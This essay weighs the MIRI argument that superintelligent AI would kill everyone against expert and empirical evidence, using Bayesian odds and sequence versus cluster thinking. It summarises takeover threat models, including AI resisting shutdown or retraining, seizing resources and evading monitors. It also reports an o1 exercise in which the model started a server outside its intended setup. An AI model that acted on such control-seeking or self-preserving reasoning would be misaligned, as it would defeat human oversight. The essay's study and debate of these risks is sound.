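# Weighing One Confident Argument About AI Against Wider Expert and Empirical Evidence

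## What it means to weigh one argument against everything else

A first-principles argument derives a conclusion from general claims about how things work rather than from records of similar cases. The best-known one about artificial intelligence (AI) concludes that every human will die, and some people who accept it are nearly certain of this. Much of the other available evidence does not clearly support that conclusion. Experts typically give human extinction a much lower probability, the reasoning used in most academic disciplines does not lead to it, and people have taken the behaviour of existing AI systems as evidence both for and against it. Someone who knows all this but cannot find a mistake in the argument has to weigh the two together, and there is no agreed method for doing so. The same difficulty arises whenever a tidy argument predicts an event that has never happened before.

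### The argument in five steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that came out in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, and Soares is its president. A shorter version, MIRI's *The Problem*, went up on the institute's website that February. Stripped down, the reasoning runs like this:

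1. AI can surpass humans at almost every mental task, and sooner or later someone will build AI that does.
2. Developers train such systems instead of designing them, and training does not let them choose the goals a system ends up with.
3. The goals that come out of training will not include human welfare.
4. A system with such goals gains by taking control away from humans.
5. It would succeed.

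The conclusion is that everyone on Earth dies if anyone builds such a system with "anything remotely like current techniques". Kraus (2025) quotes it at length in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the security site Lawfare.

AI of this kind is usually called artificial superintelligence (ASI). Yudkowsky and Soares do not say when ASI will arrive, but they think it will, because companies are trying to build it and expect to profit, AI systems may take over the work of improving AI, and no law of physics prevents silicon from matching brains. MIRI adds a reason to doubt that progress will stall near human ability. Human brains could not have evolved to be much larger without a wider birth canal, which would have made walking harder, but a company that wants ten times the computing power can often connect ten times as many chips.

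To train an AI system, a developer starts with billions of random numbers, called weights, that determine how the system turns an input into an output. An automated process then feeds the system examples and adjusts each weight slightly, depending on whether that weight made the right answer more or less probable, and repeats this billions of times. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) likens this to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about photosynthesis. The system works, but nobody can tell from the finished weights how it will behave in a new situation.

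MIRI counts a system as goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has feelings about that outcome. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, qualifies because it finds another plan when one is blocked. On this account, training a system to finish long tasks full of obstacles is training it to be persistent. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a hacking exercise in which OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files from a server that the programmers had forgotten to start. The model found an open port, started the server and retrieved the files.

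*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports its claim that an AI's goals would leave people out mainly with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who found energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar. Once they had the technology, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but not nourishing. A developer who rewards an AI system for winning human approval may likewise end up with a system whose goal merely coincided with approval during training. With more power over its surroundings, the system might find that drugging people serves that goal better. MIRI holds that most possible goals would be very bad for humans. It rejects the idea that ignorance of the details makes good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as not knowing whether a lottery ticket will win doesn't make the odds even. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that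 AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". This matters because a system with some slight regard for humans might leave them enough to live on.

Nearly any goal would lead an AI system to take control, because the system would do worse at that goal if someone switched it off or retrained it towards a different one, and more energy and matter would help with almost any goal. This doesn't require malice, just as people who clear a forest for farmland mostly have nothing against orangutans. Some economists' reasoning, based on Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, suggests that a stronger party still gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party gains more by replacing the weaker one, as people did with horses once they had cars.

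To argue that AI would win, MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary humans, or about two hundred years of thought a week. MIRI concedes that physical experiments would slow such a nation down but expects it to avoid most of the delay. Nobody can say what the AI would do, but according to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares separate "hard calls", such as the route a takeover would follow, from "easy calls", such as who would win. A novice playing the chess engine Stockfish, for example, can predict the result but not the moves Stockfish will make.

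### What stands on the other side

Some objections dispute a particular step in the argument. Kraus points out that no engineer supervised natural selection or paused it to run tests and change course, so the sugar analogy may mislead. He also doubts that superior intelligence guarantees victory, because companies could tighten their security, use cheap AI models to monitor the powerful ones, and rely on the many other AI systems that would exist by then. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer objections like these directly. They reply, for instance, that nobody would know how to keep those other systems on humanity's side.

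Other evidence bears on the conclusion without addressing any step of the argument. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists ten separate arguments that AI endangers humanity's survival, and one of them is expert opinion. The median experts it cites take the danger seriously but put the risk far lower than MIRI does. AI Impacts also warns that, to its knowledge, none of these experts have shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years away. Evidence from whole disciplines is indirect in the same way. An economist may see no sign of extinction in how economies absorbed earlier technologies without identifying which of the five steps fails. The record of AI systems is harder to classify, since Kraus, writing in late 2025, took comfort in AI's descent from comparatively harmless chat assistants, while Yudkowsky and Soares draw alarming examples from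 the same lineage.

Most of the difficulty comes from indirect evidence, which suggests that an argument is wrong without identifying the error. If several lines of thought that would normally point to a catastrophe of this size do not, the argument is more likely to contain an error, even if nobody can find it. A believer in the argument will be tempted to dismiss such evidence because it doesn't identify an error, but that seems too quick. People who agree that the evidence counts still disagree widely about how much more likely it makes an error.

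### Credence, odds and likelihood ratios

Probability lets us state the disagreement precisely. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Odds express the same thing as a ratio, so a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, meaning one chance that the claim is true for every four that it is false.

Evidence changes the odds by multiplication. The multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that someone starts at odds of 1 to 4 and then meets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8:

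new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (1 to 4) × 8 = 8 to 4 = 2 to 1

Odds of 2 to 1 mean two chances in three, so the credence has risen from 20% to about 67%. Evidence against the claim has a ratio below one. If the same person next finds evidence that is eight times more probable if the claim is false than if it is true, the odds return to 1 to 4.

The final credence depends on the starting point as much as on the evidence. Another person who begins at odds of 1 to 99, a credence of 1%, and accepts the same ratio of 8 ends at 8 to 99, or about 7%. These two people could agree about every page of the book and still hold very different credences.

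Applying the rule to an argument is harder. The relevant ratio is the probability of meeting an argument this persuasive if its conclusion is true, divided by the probability of meeting one if its conclusion is false. Clever people fairly often build persuasive cases for false conclusions, which limits the ratio, but nobody can look up its value. Two arguments with a ratio of 8 each can be multiplied to give 64 only if they are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, and AI Impacts cautions that its ten arguments often do not rest on independent evidence. The caution applies equally to reassuring evidence, since a hundred experts who have read the same few essays do not provide a hundred separate observations.

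In discussions of AI, P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or permanent loss of control. Definitions vary, so a figure means little without its definition. MIRI reports that its research leadership would put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Someone who expects such a response could accept that figure and still have a much lower P(doom) overall.

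### Models, track records and other people

People taking the inside view judge a case by a model of how it works, while people taking the outside view judge it by how similar cases turned out. A family that plans a new kitchen task by task and estimates three weeks is taking the inside view. A neighbour who asks how long the last ten kitchens on the street took is taking the outside view, and will probably come closer, because people who plan from the inside tend to underestimate costs and delays.

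The five steps mostly take the inside view. An outside view of superintelligence is hard to form because it depends on what we compare superintelligence to. If we compare it to past alarms about new technologies, extinction looks improbable, because humanity survived all of them. A more worrying comparison, from the list of arguments that AI Impacts compiled, treats AI as a second species with abilities superior to those of humans, who dominate other animals through their superior abilities. The list also includes the reply that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them.

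Deference means moving one's credence towards another person's because that person holds it. It is attractive to anyone who cannot judge the five steps, since it requires no opinion about them, but it is only as reliable as the other person's judgement on such questions.

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities. Superintelligence looks like a case of it. Kraus observes that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone. A reader who expects gradual change is using a different model, so more careful estimates of the same quantities would not settle the disagreement.

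### Is it valid, is it credible, and what should anyone do?

Disputes about the book often go in circles because the people in them are answering different questions.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so a valid argument can still have absurd premises. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* ("x-risk" is short for "existential risk") sets out an argument closely related to Yudkowsky and Soares's, in which the conclusion follows if three premises hold. The five-line version above is not quite valid, because a system could take control and leave people alive, much as powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out. MIRI fills the gap between defeat and extinction by claiming that a system indifferent to humans would use up the resources they live on, remove them as potential rivals, or make the planet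 uninhabitable with waste heat from its construction work. With that claim added, the logic holds up reasonably well, and the remaining dispute is about the premises.

How far to believe the conclusion is a separate question, because the premises are uncertain. MIRI says only that ASI is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals, and a conclusion that depends on several such premises inherits the doubt in each. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, which defends *If Anyone Builds It* against a blogger's critical review, distinguishes the claim that everyone will die from the claim that a reader should be more than 90% confident of it, and holds that the book argues only for the first. The distinction is real, but Yudkowsky and Soares still have to justify their confidence, because they describe their conclusion as an easy call and their institute publishes a numerical estimate.

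What to do depends on how likely a person thinks the outcome is, how bad it would be, and the downsides of preventing it, among other things. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten might support a halt because they find that risk intolerable, while someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain might oppose it as unenforceable. Kraus finds Yudkowsky's confidence premature but also writes that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. These views are consistent, although critics of the book sometimes write as if refuting the claim that extinction is nearly certain also defeated the case for a halt, and its supporters sometimes write as if the case for a halt proved that claim.

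People have proposed four ways to combine a confident argument with everything else. The first is to follow the strongest argument and accept its conclusion until someone finds a flaw in the reasoning. The second is to weigh many considerations, consulting several imperfect perspectives and limiting how much any one of them can change the overall judgement. The third, suggested by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is to treat one's own mind as a group of specialists, or subagents, in which a very confident specialist in AI must still persuade the one who knows economics. The fourth is to defer to other people, on the grounds that their judgement, individually or pooled, is probably better than one's own.

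## The case for trusting one strong argument

An expert's opinion is evidence because the expert has probably seen good reasons for it. Someone who can examine those reasons directly needs the opinion much less. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, and it is the best reason people have for following the strongest argument when most experts reject its conclusion.

### What an expert's opinion adds

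Yudkowsky imagines a man named Arthur who hears two surprising claims about rocks, one from a famous geologist and one from a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record. Neither gives any reasons. Arthur thinks the geologist's claim is 90% likely to be true and the boy's 10%, which seems reasonable. Both then present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out. If Arthur can follow the technical material, the geologist now has at best a minor advantage. But if one person gives Arthur a good argument about physics and another gives him a bad one, learning that both are physicists, or that both are clowns, hardly narrows the gap in credibility between their claims.

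Yudkowsky explains the difference with a causal diagram:

truth of the claim → quality of the arguments for it → what experts believe

True claims tend to have better arguments, experts see those arguments, and they change their minds. Expert belief is therefore connected to the truth only through the arguments, and for someone who already knows how good the arguments are, it adds nothing:

P(true, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(true, given the argument)

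This is called screening off. Yudkowsky's example is a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should think the pavement is 9% likely to be slippery. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should say 90%, whether or not they also know it is night.

To use the equation, Arthur has to know how good the argument is, and usually he has only an impression. Suppose half of all arguments of some kind are sound, and Arthur judges them correctly four times in five. When one convinces him, the odds that it is sound are 4 to 1. If an expert who is right equally often, and whose mistakes are independent of Arthur's, then rejects the same argument, the odds fall back to 1 to 1. The expert's rejection would not change the odds if Arthur were infallible.

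Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can do entirely without authority. A good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a step in the argument may take intuitions from thirty years of experience. He thinks people should trust E. T. Jaynes, a leading writer on probability, slightly more than they trust Yudkowsky when both say the same thing. But he also holds that "algebra trumps authority", and he found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

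Algebra is the easiest case, though, since anyone who knows the rules can check each line. The claim that training will give an AI system goals that exclude human welfare can't be checked that way. A reader can understand every sentence of MIRI's argument for it and still misjudge how likely it is, so expert disagreement should continue to carry some weight.

### Waiting for data, or for other people

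Yudkowsky's *Blind Empiricism* (2017), a chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, replies to people who distrust big theories no matter who proposes them. It begins by conceding their best evidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts who rely heavily on simple, overarching theories forecast substantially worse on average. In a 2002 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, people who described their Christmas shopping plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only estimated when they would finish expected to be done four days before. Both groups finished three days before Christmas on average.

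Yudkowsky complains that people learn this lesson and then apply it everywhere. He gives three conversations as examples, but warns that his versions are unfair to the other people in them. In one, he had asked to see the design of AI experiments before anyone told him the results, so that he could try to predict them. He wanted the practice because he thinks that with AI smarter than humans, failing to foresee a result could be fatal. He also wanted his predictions on record so that neither side could change its standards after seeing the results. A MIRI supporter with a strong technical background objected. Yudkowsky suspects that the supporter heard "making a prediction" as "making a prediction instead of doing the experiment".

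Yudkowsky also describes a conversation with the founder of a company whose product he disguises as snowshoes. The founder assumed that the company would grow no larger than the average company in a related industry, which Yudkowsky disguises as flippers. Yudkowsky pointed out that customers used the two products quite differently, and asked how many of the snowshoes already in use would be worth replacing with the new kind. This sounded like optimism or fantasy to the founder. But the average flipper company is a good guide only if the two businesses are alike in the ways that matter, and nobody can tell whether they are without some model of the customers.

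People who compare superintelligence to different past cases reach a stalemate that Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". He thinks the only way out is to think about causes. He points to the first moon rocket, whose path engineers could plot before launch because they had a good theory of how it would move.

Yudkowsky says repeatedly that observation still has to test the theory. That requires theorists who drop a refuted theory quickly. He grants that the vast majority of people fail at this and that they might do better just to collect observations. He would still rather see twenty aspiring rationalists "fail painfully" until one of them learns the skill than have nobody who possesses it. That might be a good way to produce theorists, but it's less reassuring to someone deciding whether to believe a particular theorist, because that theorist may well be one of the nineteen who haven't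 learned the skill.

*Inadequate Equilibria* also argues against what Yudkowsky calls modest epistemology, roughly the view that people shouldn't trust their own reasoning over everyone else's. One defender of it suggested that we treat every brain as a receiver that picks up a signal, with no reason to presume our own is better than average. Yudkowsky asked why the man didn't then believe in God, since most people do. The man replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky argues that anyone who makes that exception is already trusting his own judgement about when to disagree.

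His other objection is that modesty requires people to discard information. A person may know that they have studied common reasoning errors, practised avoiding them and seen their results improve. Under modesty, as Yudkowsky understands it, they should set this aside and consider only the reliability of people who believe they reason well. By the same rule, someone wide awake should think there is about a one in three chance that they are asleep, since dreamers also believe they are awake.

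Few people would defend such an extreme rule. *Against Modesty's Bailey*, an essay on the same dispute, accepts that other people's opinions are evidence but rejects the claim that nobody may favour their own view over the experts' without specific information that the experts lack. Yudkowsky also warns against abusing the freedom he defends. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, another chapter of the book, he writes that sloppy thinkers will find a reason to dismiss the experts in every field they look at, whether or not anything is wrong there.

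He gives an example of his own judgement failing. He wanted to write a careful script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, while his colleague Anna Salamon wanted to find some volunteers and improvise. She understood his reasons and still disagreed. He trusted his own view and spent a couple of months on the script, which failed miserably when an experienced group leader tried it. Giving weight to her disagreement would have helped him a great deal, because he had judged the arguments wrongly, although according to the diagram it should have added little once he had examined them himself.

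### Ruling out a perpetual motion machine

In late 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about AI in a series of written conversations that Soares moderated. Much of their disagreement was about how far anyone can trust a deep theory, a general theory that people can apply with confidence to cases unlike any they have seen. The theory they discussed was about the pursuit of goals. Its formal version is expected utility theory, in which an agent assigns a value to each possible outcome of an action, weights each value by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thinks that any AI capable of achieving difficult outcomes will behave roughly like this, whatever its design.

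Yudkowsky compares his confidence to a physicist's confidence that a perpetual motion machine won't work. Because energy is conserved, the physicist doesn't need to find the faulty part or look up what happened to earlier machines, even if the inventor has added dozens of wheels and magnets. Yudkowsky thinks someone with a clever scheme for an AI that is powerful enough to transform the world but has no tendency to seize control is in much the same position as the inventor. He complains that many of his critics have never found a simple pattern, relied on it in an unfamiliar case and been right.

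The comparison has some merit. Physicists can use Noether's theorem to derive the conservation of energy from the more basic fact that the laws of physics don't change over time. Someone who understands the derivation can reject the conclusion only by finding a mistake in it or by denying the basic fact. Asking for the theory's track record at that point can look like a way to avoid that work. This is another example of screening off, but here the argument screens off a theory's track record rather than an expert's credentials.

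But physicists learned that the laws don't change over time by observing the world, so the derivation only moves the need for evidence to an earlier step. Thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, also made surprising predictions before people could rely on it without checking. In 1849 the engineer James Thomson noted that water expands as it freezes and can therefore lift a weight. He reasoned that if pressure had no effect on the freezing point, someone could use this expansion to get work for nothing, so pressure must lower the freezing point. His brother William, later Lord Kelvin, confirmed the effect by experiment soon afterwards. A physicist today can ignore the record of perpetual motion machines because thermodynamics has a very long record of successes like this one. Yudkowsky's theory of goals has no comparable record for AI.

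Supporters of expected utility theory can try to test it on bacteria. Many bacteria can convert one substance into another and back again, and doing both at once would waste energy. If cells are economical, it should be possible to assign each substance a value such that cells suppress any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. A cell that broke this rule would count heavily against the theory if nobody could find a hidden benefit. If cells followed the rule, that would support the theory, but it would be weaker evidence about an AI system that a company had trained for a few months, because natural selection has had billions of years to make bacteria economical.

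A theory can also be correct but not apply to the case at hand. Natural selection is as well established as anything in biology, but the way it shaped human tastes may not be a good guide to how training adjusts an AI model's weights. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a critic should name the difference between the two processes and show why it matters. That seems fair, as long as anyone who extends a theory to a new subject also has to show that it applies there.

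### What did the theory predict?

Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether, between about 2008 and 2015, he had predicted anything AI would be able to do before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Yudkowsky answered, "[N]ot especially that come to mind?" He added that his model isn't supposed to predict such things, apart from "a rare flash of predictability".

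An outcome may be easy to predict even when the path to it is not, so it isn't evasive for a theory to predict only the outcome. But people can't come to trust such a theory the way they came to trust thermodynamics, by seeing its predictions confirmed, if its only firm prediction is that everyone dies. Nobody would be alive to confirm it.

Yudkowsky agreed that other people's predictions count as evidence for their views. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, did better than he had expected from making existing designs larger. He treated this as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, because Amodei had made "something like an advance prediction about it". Yudkowsky had also insisted in *Blind Empiricism* on putting predictions on record.

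The two men then looked for a test on which their predictions would differ. Ngo suggested giving people at the tenth percentile of intelligence an economics textbook to study for a month, and comparing their answers with GPT-3's on questions such as whether printing more money raises inflation. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook, and said that in a fair test people would read something like a thousand online arguments about inflation and practise writing their own. Ngo then proposed a future model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky thought a model could do that by rearranging points it had read on the internet, without any ability to do science. He also didn't trust peer review much, so well-reviewed papers written by an AI wouldn't have counted against his view either. Ngo didn't find this unreasonable, but said it made it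 harder to find tests on which they disagreed.

Yudkowsky did commit to a few points. He said it would be "quite weird" if AI systems that could converse like humans and run their own companies remained poor at science for a long time. In a comment on a summary by Ngo, he allowed that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, before the world ended. He was much less willing to say the same of an AI that could design molecular machines. People can check these statements, but someone who thinks AI will probably turn out fine could agree with all of them.

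Yudkowsky also kept part of his argument private. He said he had specific ideas about how AGI would work, but that publishing a correct theory of AI capabilities would be "a disservice to Earth", while an argument from an incorrect one would be unsound. He may be right about the danger, but listeners can't judge an argument on its merits alone if its author withholds part of it. They also have to judge Yudkowsky himself, and for that they need the kind of record Ngo was asking about.

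Yudkowsky tried to get around the problem by suggesting that learning almost any specifics about AGI would move people in a predictable direction, away from estimating its computing needs by analogy with the human brain. Ngo replied that learning specifics had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position on a related question. He had once found fairly compelling the argument that AI would leap ahead because humans had leapt ahead of chimpanzees. After studying the case more closely, he attributed much of the human leap to culture, which let people accumulate skills over generations. AI systems learn from human culture from the beginning of training, so they won't get that boost later.

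Yudkowsky answered that AI has advantages of its own, such as the ease of adding more computers. He also expected some strange thresholds in the history of AI, as there had been in human history. Ngo doubted there would be many, because people will fill in for whatever the AI systems of the day can't do, which should make their effects more gradual. By this stage a deep theory wasn't settling the disagreement. They were now disagreeing about brains, culture and computers, and both were relying on models they hadn't proved.

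Ngo also argued that many predictions of doom that seemed compelling at the time had failed because problems become easier to understand, publicise and solve as they get closer, and early arguments tend to leave out what people will do later. He went on to doubt that this effect justified as much optimism about preventing an AI disaster as he had first expressed.

### Why not add up many weak arguments?

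Someone might accept that arguments can outweigh authority and still wonder why one argument should outweigh a dozen smaller points on the other side. The usual answer on forums where people debate these questions is that anyone who wants a conclusion to be true can think of twenty weak reasons for it, but wanting it doesn't make a rigorous argument any easier to find. People who mostly talk to others on their own side will also hear plenty of weak arguments for that side and few against it.

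Two sides in a debate might each have fifty weak arguments, while one side also has a strong one. A sensible debater with a strong argument presents only that one. The audience then hears fifty arguments against one, even though the side that presented one has fifty-one, and anyone who judges by counting arguments will pick the wrong side.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, writes in *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* (2023) that he decided some time ago that one strong argument beats many weak ones. He passes on a friend's suggestion that people judge a case by the average quality of its arguments, so adding mediocre arguments to a good one makes the case less persuasive. He had noticed something like this when people asked why he expected AGI soon. He would list his reasons, starting with the most important, and as soon as he reached a dubious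 one, the whole conversation would turn to it. He suspects he would have done better to stop after two.

When someone offers several bad arguments, there is reason to trust them less, because they have shown poor judgement and their strong argument is more likely to have a flaw nobody has spotted. Averaging the arguments is therefore understandable, but the bad ones don't change whether the strong one is sound.

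Many weak arguments can outweigh one strong argument. Fifty independent arguments with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 each have a combined ratio of about 117, far more than a single argument with a ratio of 8. The strong argument outweighs them only if they overlap, were cherry-picked, or could be produced just as easily for a false claim as for a true one. This is often the case in politics, but there is no reason to assume it about every collection of modest evidence. A strong argument is also one that would be hard to construct if its conclusion were false. An argument can go unrefuted without meeting this standard, especially when it is about a machine that nobody has built.

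One reply to Kokotajlo suggests weighing evidence differently depending on the circumstances. Adding up the evidence is best when the pieces are independent and unfiltered. Averaging is useful for judging a stranger who is trying to persuade you. When most of what you hear is noise, and much of it probably comes from the same few sources, it can be better to remember only the strongest evidence on each side. This last rule comes closest to following the strongest argument, but it also requires finding the strongest argument on the other side. Someone convinced by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would still have to look for the best case that superintelligent AI would leave people alive, and judge it with the same care.

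## The case for weighing many considerations

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician and former analyst at GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, used to look for one strong argument on every important question, including whether donors should fund work to reduce the risks from AI. His arguments on that question depended on assumptions, such as what kind of AI people would build by default, and new evidence kept changing his mind about them. He expected his views to settle, but they didn't. Meanwhile, he noticed that on such questions, new information supported the existing views of some people he knew more often than it supported his. The reasons they gave seemed almost too weak to mention. In 2013 he concluded that their judgment was reliable because they used several such reasons at once.

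### Six weak arguments about choosing a degree

Sinick's example is the claim that majoring in a quantitative subject raises a student's expected earnings. Graduates in engineering, computer science and finance earn more than most others. Outside medicine, law and management, the best-known highly paid jobs are in finance and software, which require quantitative skills. Quantitative subjects attract intelligent students, so a degree in one signals intelligence to employers. Students in these subjects also get clearer feedback when they are wrong, which may make them better thinkers in general. Conventional wisdom holds that these degrees raise earnings. Sinick also knew many clever people who enjoyed attacking conventional wisdom, and none of them had attacked this claim.

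He can think of an objection to each of these arguments. For example, the graduates may have been more able to begin with, or school mathematics may be enough for the jobs. He is still about 90% confident in the claim, because all six arguments would have to fail to leave it without support. If each has an even chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is about 1.5%.

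Likelihood ratios measure the combined strength of several weak arguments better than the chance that all of them fail, since one weak argument that holds up doesn't prove much. A credence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and someone who starts at even odds can get there with six independent arguments that each have a likelihood ratio of only 1.44. Four arguments would need ratios of about 1.73, and eight would need about 1.32. This makes plausible Sinick's claim that four to eight independent weak arguments can justify confidence in a conclusion.

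His six arguments are not fully independent, as he admits. If the best-paid jobs require quantitative skills, graduates with those skills will earn more, so his first two arguments overlap. Conventional wisdom probably comes from people noticing the same pattern. If only three separate arguments remain, and each multiplies the odds by 1.44, the credence is 75%.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

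Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, faced a related problem when evaluating charities. In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he describes two ways of making a decision. A person using sequence thinking builds one model, breaks the decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A person using cluster thinking looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs what each one recommends, limiting each perspective's influence according to how reliable it seems.

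Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker estimates how much good each does per dollar, then discounts the estimates for everything that might be wrong with them. In his example, the vaccine charity's estimate is halved twice. The space charity's estimate loses 95% because the calculation is speculative, 75% because the organisation may not be competent, 80% because experts prefer the vaccine charity, and another 95% because charities like the vaccine charity have a better record. Together, these discounts divide the vaccine charity's estimate by 4 and the space charity's by 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times larger, and it easily could be, since the calculation counts everyone who might ever live on other planets.

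The cluster thinker considers the same facts but doesn't multiply them together. The calculation for the vaccine charity is fairly trustworthy and favours it. The calculation for the space charity favours that charity, but counts for little because it is so uncertain. The quality of the organisation, expert opinion and the track record all favour the vaccine charity, so the cluster thinker chooses it.

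For a cluster thinker, an uncertain perspective has limited weight however extreme its conclusion. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. So Yudkowsky and Soares can't give their argument about AI more weight just by raising the number of deaths they predict from millions to billions. They would have to make it more robust, which for Karnofsky means roughly that people would still accept it if they had more information, perspectives and intelligence.

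An argument doesn't earn much weight with Karnofsky just because nobody has found a flaw in it. He is willing to tell someone that he sees no problem with their reasoning but is "not placing much weight on it anyway". He is more persuaded by better support for a premise, even one that both sides already accept, and by unrelated arguments for the same conclusion. For example, he took the case for giving to poor countries more seriously when he learned that sceptical estimates of the cost of saving a life there were still impressive and that aid agencies had helped to eradicate smallpox.

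Karnofsky has several reasons for the limit. A single missing or badly estimated premise can ruin a long chain of reasoning. People who build successful prediction systems usually combine several models, and if one model gave an answer ten billion times larger than the rest, they would suspect a coding error. He also imagines a drunk person who has thought of a good argument for jumping from a height. This person would use the same impaired judgement to allow for being drunk, so a firm rule against straying far from normal behaviour is safer. Expert opinion also often indicates which conclusion the arguments nobody has thought of yet will support, so there is reason to keep listening to experts even after examining the arguments they have given.

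The limit may look arbitrary, but ordinary statistics can produce something like it. Karnofsky published a formal version of his idea, and Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, applied it in a comment by weighting each estimate *e* by the inverse square of its uncertainty *u*:

combined estimate = (e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂²) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂²)

Suppose a well-tested model gives a project's value as 10, give or take 5, and a speculative model gives it as 1,000, give or take 1,000. The combined estimate is about 10.02. If the speculative estimate rises to a million, give or take a million, the combined estimate falls to almost exactly 10. But if the speculative model's owner claims a margin of error of only 10 on that million, the combined estimate jumps to about 200,000. The formula doesn't correct for people overrating their own models, and much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Soares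 and their critics is about whether the two overrate theirs.

Beckstead worried instead that the formula's answer could be too low. If one model estimates 1,000, give or take 10, and another estimates 10,000, give or take 100, the formula gives about 1,089. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that when two confident models disagree this much, one of them is badly wrong and the truth probably isn't in between, so people should go back and check the assumptions of both. That seems like good advice for someone who finds one model in which extinction is nearly certain and another in which it is very unlikely.

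Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, often without settling how likely anything is. He warns that limiting the influence of a speculative argument is different from calling its conclusion very improbable. So someone who declines to act on the five steps because they are too uncertain hasn't shown that humanity will survive.

### What sequence thinking does better

Karnofsky believes the world needs more sequence thinking even more than it needs more cluster thinking. Most people stay too close to what seems normal, and following a chain of reasoning without stopping to check it against expert opinion or history is a good way to find ideas they have missed. It also makes disagreement easier to resolve, because other people can see each step and dispute it. A cluster thinker's judgement may come from dozens of half-remembered patterns that are hard to describe, let alone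 criticise.

He also thinks that sequence thinking leads to deeper understanding. In his experience, people who rely on it ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but come to understand it very well, while people who rely on cluster thinking often have sensible opinions from the start but improve much less with study. He expects deep understanding to help people make good predictions in radically unfamiliar situations, and superintelligence would certainly be one. He adds that people get this benefit only if they keep testing what they think they understand.

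In the GiveWell essay, Karnofsky recommends sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for making the final choice. He also admits that he has sometimes given sequence arguments too little weight because he didn't realise how much work had gone into them. For example, people concerned with humanity's long-term future had views about which global catastrophes are most worrying, and these first struck him as naive chains of logic.

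### When five considerations are really one

Suppose someone starts at even odds on the claim that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and then meets an argument for it with a likelihood ratio of 20. Their credence rises to 95%. They go on to find five considerations against the claim, each of which is twice as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. If the five are independent, the odds become:

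20 ÷ (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2) = 20 ÷ 32 = 0.625 to 1

That is a credence of 38%, so five weak considerations have outweighed a strong argument. If all five restate a single consideration, however, the person may divide by 2 only once. The odds are then 10 to 1, and the credence is 91%. Partial overlap gives results in between:

| Separate considerations among the five | Odds that the claim is true | Credence |
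|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 4 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.625 to 1 | 38% |

Often nobody knows how much the considerations overlap. Suppose each of five considerations would turn up 80% of the time if the claim were false and 40% of the time if it were true, and there is an even chance that all five are really the same one. If credence in the claim should be 38% when they are independent and 91% when they are the same, then it should be 88% under this uncertainty, rather than about halfway between the two. Finding that all five agree is evidence that they have a common source, because independent considerations often disagree and versions of the same one never do.

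Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a study that pools many indicators of whether an AI system is conscious, uses his example to explain the danger of counting related evidence twice. Two different newspapers that relied on the same wire report would be better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but worse than two that had investigated separately. The researchers acknowledge that their model unrealistically treats its indicators as independent.

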